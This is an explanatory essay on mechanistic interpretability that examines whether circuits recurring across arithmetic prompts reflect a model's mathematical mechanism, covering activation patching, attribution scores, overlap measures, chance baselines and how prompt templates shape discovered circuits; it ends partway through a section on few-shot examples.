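# Do consistent activation patterns across mathematical prompts show that a circuit is fundamental?

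## Circuits in language models and the inference from consistency

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its behavior. Much of this research on large language models concerns circuits, which are small subsets of a model's internal parts, and sometimes of the connections between them, that account for most of the model's performance on one task. Arithmetic is a common test case because researchers can generate as many problems as they like and know the answer to each.

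Researchers who study arithmetic in language models often find that the same parts of a model are active across many prompts, and infer that these parts are the mechanism the model uses to calculate. This inference depends on several separate assumptions. Identifying them requires knowing how a language model is built and how researchers look for circuits in it.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks) and converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position, known as the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer holds two kinds of component: a set of attention heads, which together form an attention block, and an MLP block (short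 for multilayer perceptron). Every component takes the residual stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update that one layer makes at one position as

new h = old h + a + m

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention block and m is the output of the MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

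Attention heads move information between positions. Given "44 + 22 =", the model has to produce its answer at the equals sign. The residual stream there at first holds nothing about 44 or 22, so attention heads must bring that information from the earlier tokens. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the same length as the residual stream, which is added back to it. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons, and a large model has thousands of them in every layer. The activation of a head, block or neuron is the value it outputs on a given input.

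Since every component adds to the same stream, the output of one can influence any component in a later layer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore treat the model as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a small subgraph. Researchers choose what counts as a node. Some studies use whole heads and MLP blocks, others use single neurons, and others use features that a second network has learned to pick out of the activations. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call "circuit" an operational term for this reason. The circuit a study reports depends on how the researchers define the graph, select the edges and measure success.

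### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

A unit can be active on every arithmetic prompt without influencing the answer. To find the units that do affect the answer, researchers usually use activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation on one prompt with its activation on another, and observe how the output changes. The two prompts must be nearly identical but have different answers. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) pairs the clean prompt "44 + 22 =", whose answer is 66, with the corrupted prompt "44 - 22 =", whose answer is 22.

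The experiment also needs a metric. De Varda and colleagues take the log-probability of the answer to the plus problem and subtract the log-probability of the answer to the minus problem, then rescale the difference so that it equals 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. (They use the answers that the model itself gives, right or wrong, so that the metric still works in formats where the model usually fails.) Patching then takes three runs:

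1. The model processes "44 + 22 =", and the researcher stores the activation of every unit.
2. The model processes "44 - 22 =", which gives the baseline.
3. The model processes "44 - 22 =" again, but the researcher overwrites one unit's activation with the value from the first run and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

If the metric rises from 0 to 0.3 in the third run, that one unit has restored 30% of the preference for 66 over 22. The researcher repeats the third run for every unit of interest.

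Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, while noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the two can find different units. Suppose the answer requires both unit A and unit B. Denoising misses both, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. If A or B is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Real models have this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, "backup heads" that normally contribute little take over, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

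Patching finds only units whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts in the example begin with 44, so a unit that only registers that number has the same output in both runs and scores zero, however much the calculation depends on it. Li and Subramani instead pair an addition problem such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =" with another addition problem that has different operands. This finds units that handle the numbers but misses units that only register the plus sign. Two studies can therefore both report a circuit for arithmetic after searching for partly different things.

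Patching every unit separately takes one run of the model per unit, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients. Li and Subramani give the formula as

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric

The metric is the log-probability of the correct answer, and the gradient is the rate at which it changes when the unit's activation on the clean prompt changes slightly. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient is 0.5. Its score is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, so corrupting this neuron would lower the log-probability of the correct answer by an estimated 1. The activation of a head or an MLP block is a vector, so its score is the sum of these products over all entries. The units with the largest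 scores in absolute value, for instance the top 10%, make up the circuit. De Varda and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and take the gradient on the corrupted prompt because they want to estimate the effect of denoising. In their work, a high positive score marks a unit that pushes the model toward the answer to the plus problem.

The formula treats the metric as a linear function of each activation. If the gradient at the clean activation is near zero, the score is small even when fully replacing the activation would change the answer. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs (Li and Subramani use five).

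### Ablation, faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency

Researchers test a candidate circuit as a whole using ablation, which removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Zero has no special meaning inside the model, and a unit may never output anything close to it in normal operation. The choice of replacement value does not always matter much, however. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

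A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, however, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Comparing a circuit with a random set of the same size can make it look much less necessary. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, removing the circuit for a multiple-choice task about object colours reduced accuracy from about 95% to 0%, but removing a random set of the same size reduced it to 30%. The necessity score is therefore about 0.32, far lower than the raw drop suggests.

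A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything outside it ablated. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance remains under this ablation. There is no agreed formula for it, and some studies compare the scores of the right and wrong answers while others compare the whole probability distribution over next tokens. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post about three published circuits, lists six ways in which such ablation experiments vary and reports that faithfulness depends heavily on them. Two of the three circuits were much less faithful than their discoverers had reported. One was the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. The post also argues that the type of ablation determines which task the circuit must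 perform, and that a set of prompts therefore has no single correct circuit.

Denoising can show that one unit is sufficient, but the sufficiency of a whole circuit is a stronger property. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. The head is still part of the mechanism, but a researcher who relied on denoising would miss it.

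### An early account of the arithmetic circuit

In 2023 Stolfo and colleagues applied these ideas to arithmetic, in what they believed to be the first mechanistic study of mathematical reasoning in transformer language models. Their main subject was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that got 67.8% of their two-number problems right. They paired questions with the same wording and operator but different operands, and copied the output of one attention or MLP block at one position from the first prompt into the second. If r is the answer to the first prompt and s the answer to the second, and P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the intervention, then

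effect = ½ × [ (Q(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(s) − Q(s)) / Q(s) ]

The effect is large when the transplanted activation makes the model give the first prompt's answer to the second prompt's question.

Effects were large in the first MLP block at the operand positions and, at the last token, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that early layers process the numbers and the operator, that attention carries this information to the end of the prompt, and that late MLP blocks compute the result there and write it into the residual stream.

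They used a good control to test the last part of this account. A late MLP block might matter because it computes the result, or only because it passes the operands along. So they repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A block that passes operands along should still have a large effect, while one that carries the result should lose most of its effect. The effects of the attention blocks changed little. The share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from the late MLP blocks at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%.

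The same contrast appeared in three other models and under several changes to the prompts:

| Setting | Share of late MLP blocks, results differ | Share, results equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, numerals | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, number words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA with extra arithmetic training) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 13.5% | 6.7% |
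| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The rows for three operands are informative because Pythia initially solved only 0.9% of these problems. Further training on such problems raised its accuracy to 39.7%, and the late MLP site emerged along with the ability. Stolfo and colleagues also used six templates for each of the four basic operators, from "How much is 44 plus 22?" to "44 + 22 =". In GPT-J, the effect of the last-token MLP blocks peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operators.

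To check whether the pattern was specific to arithmetic, they also ran GPT-J on retrieving a number from the prompt (how many of one item Paul has, when the prompt gives his counts of two) and on recalling facts, such as which country has Paris as its capital. The share of the late MLP blocks was 8.7% for retrieval and 4.2% for facts. They then ranked the 4,096 entries of the MLP block's output vector in layer 19 and compared the top 400 across tasks. They call these entries neurons, although they are not the hidden units inside the block. Arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in words shared 50% of their top 400. The overlap was 22% to 23% between arithmetic and number retrieval, and 9% to 10% between arithmetic and facts, which is about what two random rankings would give.

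This is fairly strong evidence for a division of labour between attention and late MLP blocks, but weaker evidence for one particular set of units. Changing only "2" to "two" changed half of the top 400 units. Wording may also explain part of the low overlap between retrieval and arithmetic questions, since they differ in wording as well as in whether they require a calculation. The study also did not separate the heads within each attention block, and it included no word problems.

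### The inference and its premises

Later work makes similar arguments at a finer scale. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a group of neurons in a Llama model as one addition module, in which some neurons deal with the sum modulo 2, others with the sum modulo 5, and so on. The argument combines recurrence with intervention. The paper reports that each neuron's firing pattern is similar across four tasks. The model also uses the module for questions that do not look like sums, such as what month is sixteen months after August, and an interactive display lets the reader alter the module's output while Llama answers that question.

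There is a good reason to take recurrence seriously. If a circuit captures how a model solves a task, Li and Subramani argue, the same components should turn up for different instances of the task, and a circuit that fails this test describes a particular input and not the model's algorithm. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) goes further and links the stability of circuits across arithmetic subtasks to how well a model generalizes. But a circuit that passes the test has met only one condition. The full inference needs five premises:

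1. The same units recur across varied mathematical prompts.
2. The recurrence is not due to shared wording.
3. The units cause the answers.
4. The units serve mathematics and not every task.
5. The same units perform the same computation.

From these it follows that the circuit reflects the model's mathematical capability.

The strength of the evidence from recurrence depends on how the prompts vary. A thousand two-digit additions in one sentence frame differ only in their numbers. If every prompt ends in an equals sign, heads that respond to equals signs may fetch the operands each time, and the same heads will recur as long as the layout stays the same. Patching does not remove this problem, because a head that fetches operands when it detects an equals sign carries different numbers in the clean and corrupted runs and therefore scores highly. A head that only detects the sign scores zero,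 since the sign is present in both prompts.

Patching and ablation test the causal premise directly, but causal evidence doesn't show whether a unit has anything to do with mathematics. An MLP block that turns tokens into a form later layers can use would recur across arithmetic prompts, and removing it would ruin the model's answers to geography questions as well as its arithmetic. For this reason, Stolfo and colleagues compared arithmetic with two other tasks. Li and Subramani compared six tasks and found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are mostly not specific to one task.

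The premise about computation is the hardest to test, because discovery methods identify a set of units but don't describe what those units do. De Varda and colleagues concede that they can measure whether two formats engage the same units but cannot infer which computations those units support. The same neurons might activate differently in two formats and contribute differently to the answer. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) raise this possibility in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* When a model solves a problem in one form but fails on an equivalent one, they suggest, the two forms may use distinct circuits or may put a shared circuit into different states. The computation might also stay the same across formats without being a general method of calculation, as in the "bag of heuristics" account, which attributes arithmetic to a sparse set of neurons that encode many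 separate strategies.

### Senses of "fundamental" and "artifact"

Calling a circuit fundamental can mean that it is general, operating for all the numbers, operations and formats that the model can handle. It can also mean that the circuit is causal, or that it is specific to mathematics. A circuit can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a component that every task requires is general and causal, but not specific to mathematics.

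Two further senses of "fundamental" go beyond the five premises. A circuit is unique if no other subset of the model would account for the behaviour equally well. Researchers often assume this when they write about "the" circuit for a task, but Makou and colleagues point out that recent work increasingly challenges the assumption that each model has a single stable circuit for each task. A circuit may also be common to many models. The universality hypothesis is the idea that analogous features and circuits recur in different networks. The four models in the 2023 arithmetic study offer some support for it, but only three are independent, because Goat is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and all are small by present standards.

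"Artifact" is also ambiguous. One kind, a template artifact, is a feature of the circuit that comes from the wording or layout of the prompts. It can persist even when researchers vary the templates. For example, four of the six templates that Stolfo and colleagues used for each operator begin with "Q:" and end with "A:", so a circuit that depended on this layout would recur across most of them.

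An artifact of the sample comes from the particular prompts the researchers happened to draw. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains how such an artifact can arise. Patching gives a well-defined causal effect for a single input, but circuit discovery aims to combine many such effects into one sparse subgraph that holds in general. That subgraph is an estimate, and another draw of prompts could yield a different one, just as repeating an opinion poll yields somewhat different percentages.

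Artifacts of the discovery method come from choices such as the prompt corruption, the metric or the type of ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) returned to the arithmetic setting of Stolfo and colleagues, again in GPT-J, and found that patching results can depend unpredictably on how the prompt is corrupted. A method can even produce consistency by itself. Attribution scores grow with the size of the difference in activation, so a component with very large activations may rank near the top on every prompt without contributing to the task. Li and Subramani raise this possibility about their own circuits and test it by ablation.

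## Measuring how consistent a circuit is

Researchers call a circuit consistent when, across many prompts, its units have similar activations, they receive similar attribution scores, or interventions on them have similar effects on the model's output. A circuit can have any one of these properties without the others. Of the three, similar activations are the weakest evidence that a unit helps produce the answer.

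### Activations, attribution scores and effects

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare one unit's activations on two prompts. It is the dot product of the two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Suppose an attention head's output is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part depends only on the template and has a squared length of 9. The other depends on the numbers in the problem and has a squared length of 1. On two prompts with unrelated numbers, the head might output

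x = (3, 1, 0) and y = (3, 0, 1)

The dot product is 9 and each vector has length √10, so their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. The head looks highly consistent, although the parts of the vectors that carry the numbers have nothing in common.

Subtracting the template mean, which is the head's average output over many prompts in the same template, reveals the problem. If the number parts average out to zero, the mean is (3, 0, 0). The remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. (The average has to cover many prompts. The mean of just these two is (3, ½, ½), which would leave remainders pointing in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1.)

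Subtracting the activity that prompts share can also remove too much. If every prompt in the template is an addition problem, a signal meaning "add these numbers" is the same on all of them and disappears along with the effects of the wording. Separating the signal from those effects requires prompts that keep the operation and change the wording, or the reverse.

Attribution scores avoid part of this difficulty, because any part of a unit's output that is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts cancels out. A unit's scores are consistent if it ranks near the top across prompts, but a bias in the scoring method can also produce this pattern.

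Consistency under intervention comes closest to the evidence needed to infer a mechanism. Researchers patch or ablate the same unit on many prompts and compare the changes in the output, or they find a circuit on one set of prompts and test whether it also works on another. The results can differ from what structural overlap would suggest. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with modest edge overlap could produce equivalent outputs, and that within a model the amount of overlap hardly predicted how well a circuit transferred.

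### The Jaccard index and rank correlation

The usual measure of structural overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two circuits of 200 edges that have 100 edges in common contain 300 different edges in total, so their Jaccard index is 100/300 = 0.33. This is lower than many readers would expect for circuits that share half their edges. If two sets have the same size and a share s of each is common to both, then

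J = s / (2 − s), and therefore s = 2J / (1 + J)

A Jaccard index of 0.56 thus means that the circuits share 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.80 means that they share 89%.

The conversion fails when the circuits differ in size, because the index cannot exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. In an extreme case from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, two scoring methods applied to the same task in a small Llama model produced circuits of 7 and 448 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.016. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the large circuit must include all seven edges of the small one. The index is low because the methods disagreed about how many edges to keep, but it makes the circuits look unrelated.

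Rank correlation compares the scores without first cutting the list at some threshold. (Keeping a graded score for every unit in this way gives what some researchers call a soft circuit.) Spearman's coefficient ranks all n units on each prompt, takes the difference d between each unit's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

If four units rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one prompt and 2, 1, 3, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. This measure's weakness is that it counts every unit equally. In a graph with 32,000 edges, a circuit of 200 edges makes up 0.6% of the ranking, so ρ can be high even if the two prompts have entirely different edges at the top. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) therefore compare prompts by the ranks of all edges in absolute score and also compute the Jaccard index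 between the circuits they find for individual prompts.

### Chance overlap

Even random circuits overlap somewhat. Suppose a model has N units and two random sets each contain a fraction p of them. A given unit is in both sets with probability p², so the expected number of shared units is p²N. The two sets have 2pN members between them, and subtracting the shared ones, which this total counts twice, leaves 2pN − p²N different units. For large sets the Jaccard index is therefore close to

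p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

Two circuits chosen at random have an expected Jaccard overlap (shared units divided by all units in either circuit) of about 0.005 if each contains 1% of the units, 0.053 if each contains 10%, and 0.33 if each contains 50%. An overlap of 0.33 is therefore well above chance for small circuits, but it is what chance predicts for circuits that contain half the units.

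Circuits can easily overlap more than the chance level. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, for the indirect object identification task. It tried thousands of combinations of settings taken from published implementations, and 7,561 combinations yielded a usable circuit. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.14. For circuits of the median size, 200 out of 32,491 edges, the chance level is 0.0031, so the average overlap was about 45 times chance. But the median pair had an index of only 0.04. Part of this disagreement is again due to size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges.

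### Choosing a baseline

A uniform random baseline assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit. But discovery methods select some parts of the model more often whatever the task, for example because those parts have large activations or because most information passes through them. Two circuits can therefore overlap far more than the baseline predicts, even if they share nothing specific to their tasks.

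GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain all 12 MLP blocks and 12 randomly chosen heads would each hold 24 of the 156 components, which gives a uniform chance level of 0.083. They would share the 12 MLP blocks and, on average, one head, for an index of 13/35 = 0.37. This is more than four times the uniform level, even though the heads were chosen at random. A type-matched baseline draws random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Its expected index is also about 0.37, so the two circuits show no excess overlap relative to it. Li and Subramani matched their random sets in this way when they measured necessity.

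A layer-matched baseline corrects for depth. If two circuits each contain 10% of the model's units, all from the same quarter of the layers, each contains 40% of the units in those layers. The chance level is then 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 instead of 0.053. Overlap above this level shows that the method picks out particular units and not just a region of the model.

Random sets should also match the circuits in size, and each size must be compared separately. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how large it is, then counted how often two circuits led to different statements. Among circuits of equal size, discovered circuits disagreed in 27% of pairs and random ones in 42%. With all sizes pooled, the rates were 73% and 68%, which misleadingly made the discovered circuits look less stable, because a large random set touches every head and MLP block and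 always yields the same statement.

To test whether the shared units are specific to arithmetic, researchers need to compare arithmetic circuits with circuits for other tasks, found by the same method in the same model. A random baseline can't show this. If the Jaccard index is 0.5 between two arithmetic circuits and 0.45 between an arithmetic circuit and a geography circuit, nearly all the consistency comes from parts that both tasks use. Stolfo and colleagues used factual recall as their comparison task. A measure of recurrence within one task, such as Li and Subramani's Reuse@P, needs the same comparison before it can support a claim about mathematics.

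### Variation between samples of prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, measures how much circuits change with the sample of prompts. It finds the circuits with EAP-IG, a widely used form of attribution patching that scores edges and averages the gradient over several points.

The study covers GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. It uses three tasks:

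- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model supplies the missing name.
- In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it has to continue a phrase such as "The worker" with a verb in the right number.
- In greater-than, it continues a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

None of these tasks is arithmetic in the ordinary sense, although greater-than requires the model to compare numbers.

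Méloux and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways and repeated the search for a circuit each time. They used bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts with replacement from one dataset, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets from the same source and replaced prompts with paraphrases. For each circuit they measured the circuit error, the share of prompts on which its prediction differed from the full model's.

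They didn't paraphrase the SVA prompts, so the published averages do not all cover the same tasks. The right-hand columns below leave SVA out and average the values for the other two tasks:

| Change to the prompts | Circuit error, published | Jaccard index, published | Circuit error, IOI and greater-than | Jaccard index, IOI and greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
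| New datasets | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Later papers have cited the study as evidence of the opposite pattern. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, write that it shows circuits changing "markedly" under paraphrase, and Wu and colleagues write that paraphrased prompts can give "dramatically different" circuits. The study's averages support neither description. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had the highest overlap of the three conditions, equivalent to sharing about 89% of their edges if they are equal in size. The study itself describes them as more stable than bootstrap circuits. The misreading may come from the abstract, which lists paraphrasing among several perturbations and reports high variance without specifying which ones caused it.

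Wording can still matter. In their own experiments on GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual SVA prompts, and the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. Both results can be true because EAP-IG combines the scores of all prompts in a dataset before it selects edges. If each dataset mixes many wordings, the combined result can be stable even though single wordings rely on different edges.

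The values for individual models qualify the averages further:

| Task and model | Error, bootstrap | Jaccard, bootstrap | Error, new datasets | Jaccard, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
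| SVA, Llama | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Under paraphrase, the Jaccard index was 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 0.74 for IOI and 0.85 for greater-than in Llama Instruct.

The perfect score for SVA in GPT-2 small is trivial because that circuit has only one edge. A more serious problem is that the Llama circuits for SVA overlap well from one sample to the next, but their predictions differ from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts. A method can therefore return much the same wrong circuit every time.

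The bootstrap rows probably differ from the others in their prompts as well as in the resampling. On the original IOI dataset, without resampling, the circuit error was 0.65 for Llama, 0.69 for Llama Instruct and 0.11 for GPT-2 small, nearly the same as under bootstrap. The new datasets gave much lower errors. The difference in prompts may partly explain the gap in Jaccard index between the bootstrap and new-dataset rows.

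### Variation due to the method

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, not the model. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as though the activation changed at a constant rate between the two inputs. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives ½ × 4 = 2, while CEAP gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.

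They tested CEAP on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, keeping the templates separate. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The Jaccard index was at least as high with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often higher, and the two methods' circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

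In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found that, in transformers that recognize images, the overlap between circuits from repeated runs rose steadily with the number of images used for discovery. Low overlap between circuits from small samples may therefore show only that the samples were too small.

Collecting more prompts cannot remove differences that come from the researcher's settings. When Méloux and colleagues varied the scoring method, how scores were combined and the type of ablation in Llama Instruct, the Jaccard index between a greater-than circuit and the most typical one fell as low as 0.086. In Mahale's experiment, holding the sample of prompts fixed left the disagreement between statements at 73%, but holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59%. That experiment covers one model and one task, but it suggests that a researcher who only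 resamples prompts can seriously underestimate how uncertain a circuit is.

### A guarantee of stability

Anani and colleagues try to guarantee stability instead of only measuring it. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability q.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each unit enters the circuit.
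4. Keep the units whose inclusion rate is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Rule out those that are absent equally often, and abstain on the rest.

The final circuit contains only the units that pass the threshold. To see why they are stable, suppose someone replaces r prompts in the dataset. With probability qʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the algorithm then sees exactly what it would have seen before. The replacement can therefore change a unit's inclusion rate by at most 1 − qʳ. A unit that started above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − qʳ) is at least ½. Solving for r gives the largest number of edits that the guarantee covers:

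r = log(1.5 − τ) / log q, rounded down

With q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings for image models, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than with certainty because the method estimates the inclusion rates from a finite number of runs.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged on the edited dataset, but their argument shows only that each certified unit would still be included in a majority of the runs. A unit's inclusion rate could fall from 0.96 to 0.6, and the procedure would then abstain on that unit if rerun on that dataset.

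They tested the method on three image models (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and a language model, GPT-2 small. For the language tasks (IOI, a harder version of IOI and greater-than), they used EAP-IG to discover circuits. On ordinary test prompts, the certified circuits matched the standard circuits' 100% accuracy with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges respectively. On the harder IOI task with distracting clauses added, they reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for standard circuits. Repeating the whole procedure forty times gave an average Jaccard index of 0.973, but this check used only an image model.

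For the language tasks, which use datasets of 100 prompts, the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 edits. The larger values require a deletion rate of q = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of random draws. Because the larger guarantees come from runs with almost no data, they offer little assurance about a circuit for a task as varied as arithmetic, which the experiments did not include.

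## How a prompt template shapes the circuit that is found

A circuit can be stable across new prompts from one template even if some of its components depend on that template. The template affects the circuit through choices researchers make before the search, such as which corrupted prompt to pair with each clean one, which numbers to allow and which prompts to discard.

Most of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task about names rather than mathematics. The exception is the greater-than task, which involves numbers but no arithmetic.

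### The choice of corrupted prompt

Patching gives a unit a score of zero if the unit has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose a model has three units that all affect its answer to "44 + 22 =":

- Unit A outputs 1 if the operator is a plus sign and 0 if it is a minus sign.
- Unit B outputs the last digit of the second number.
- Unit C outputs 5 if the prompt ends in an equals sign and 0 if it doesn't.

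Let the gradients of the log-probability of 66 be 2 for unit A, −1 for unit B and 0.4 for unit C. Multiplying each gradient by the change in activation gives the attribution scores:

| Unit | Activation on "44 + 22 =" | Score against "44 − 22 =" | Score against "44 + 23 =" | Score against "44 + 22 ," |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (operator) | 1 | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B (second number) | 2 | 0 | (3 − 2) × −1 = −1 | 0 |
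| C (equals sign) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (0 − 5) × 0.4 = −2 |

With each corrupted prompt, the search finds exactly one unit. A researcher who ran the first search on a thousand sums would find unit A every time and could report perfect consistency. Another who changed the second number's last digit would find unit B just as consistently, and the two circuits would not overlap. De Varda and colleagues changed the operator and Li and Subramani changed the operands, so their searches resemble the first two searches.

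The control is to repeat the search with several kinds of corruption and report the findings for each. A unit that carries the answer would score under both arithmetic corruptions, because both change the answer from 66, one to 22 and the other to 67.

Peculiarities of the corrupted prompt can also affect how important a component appears. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and corrupted them by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. The noun and the century stay the same, so components that register only those score zero. But GPT-2's attention heads also attend less to the start year when it ends in 01. Where the heads attend should hardly depend on the year, yet corrupting the inputs that control this reduced the circuit's performance by 15%.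 Some of the apparent importance of those inputs probably comes from the choice of 01.

Hanna and colleagues recommend prompt pairs that have the same length and differ in only one or two tokens. Such pairs make a score easier to interpret, but they limit the circuit search to the effects of those tokens.

### Fixed positions and single-token numbers

In prompts like "44 + 22 =", the second number always comes directly before the equals sign, so a head that attends to a number can't be distinguished from one that attends to the preceding token. Researchers can control for this by moving the numbers, for example by adding filler words or reversing the order of the clauses, and testing the original circuit on the new prompts.

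*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) runs such transfer tests on IOI. In one set of GPT-2 circuits, the circuit from ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.41 on prompts with filler. The circuit from the filler prompts scored 0.33 on the two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit itself. Transfer tests need a circuit's score on its own template as a baseline, because when that score is low, failure on another template is little evidence of the template's effect.

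Researchers also restrict numbers and names by how they are tokenized, often to those that fill a single token. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but stores 1700 as one token, so it would almost never encounter "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues excluded all years stored as one token. These are the common years, including multiples of 100 and many years of the 20th century, so their circuit describes how GPT-2 handles less frequent years. For IOI, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses only single-token names.

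A long number in an arithmetic prompt may span several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can calculate. A search that uses only single-token numbers cannot find the components that combine them. A separate search on multi-token numbers controls for this.

### Solved examples and the filter for correct answers

Small models often answer arithmetic questions in the right form only after a few solved examples, as in "2 + 5 = 7, 31 + 14 = 45, 44 + 22 =". These few-shot examples give the prompt structure that a model can exploit without doing the addition. Induction heads, for instance, attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. At the last equals sign, they would attend to 7 and 45, which could help the model produce a number but not the correct one.

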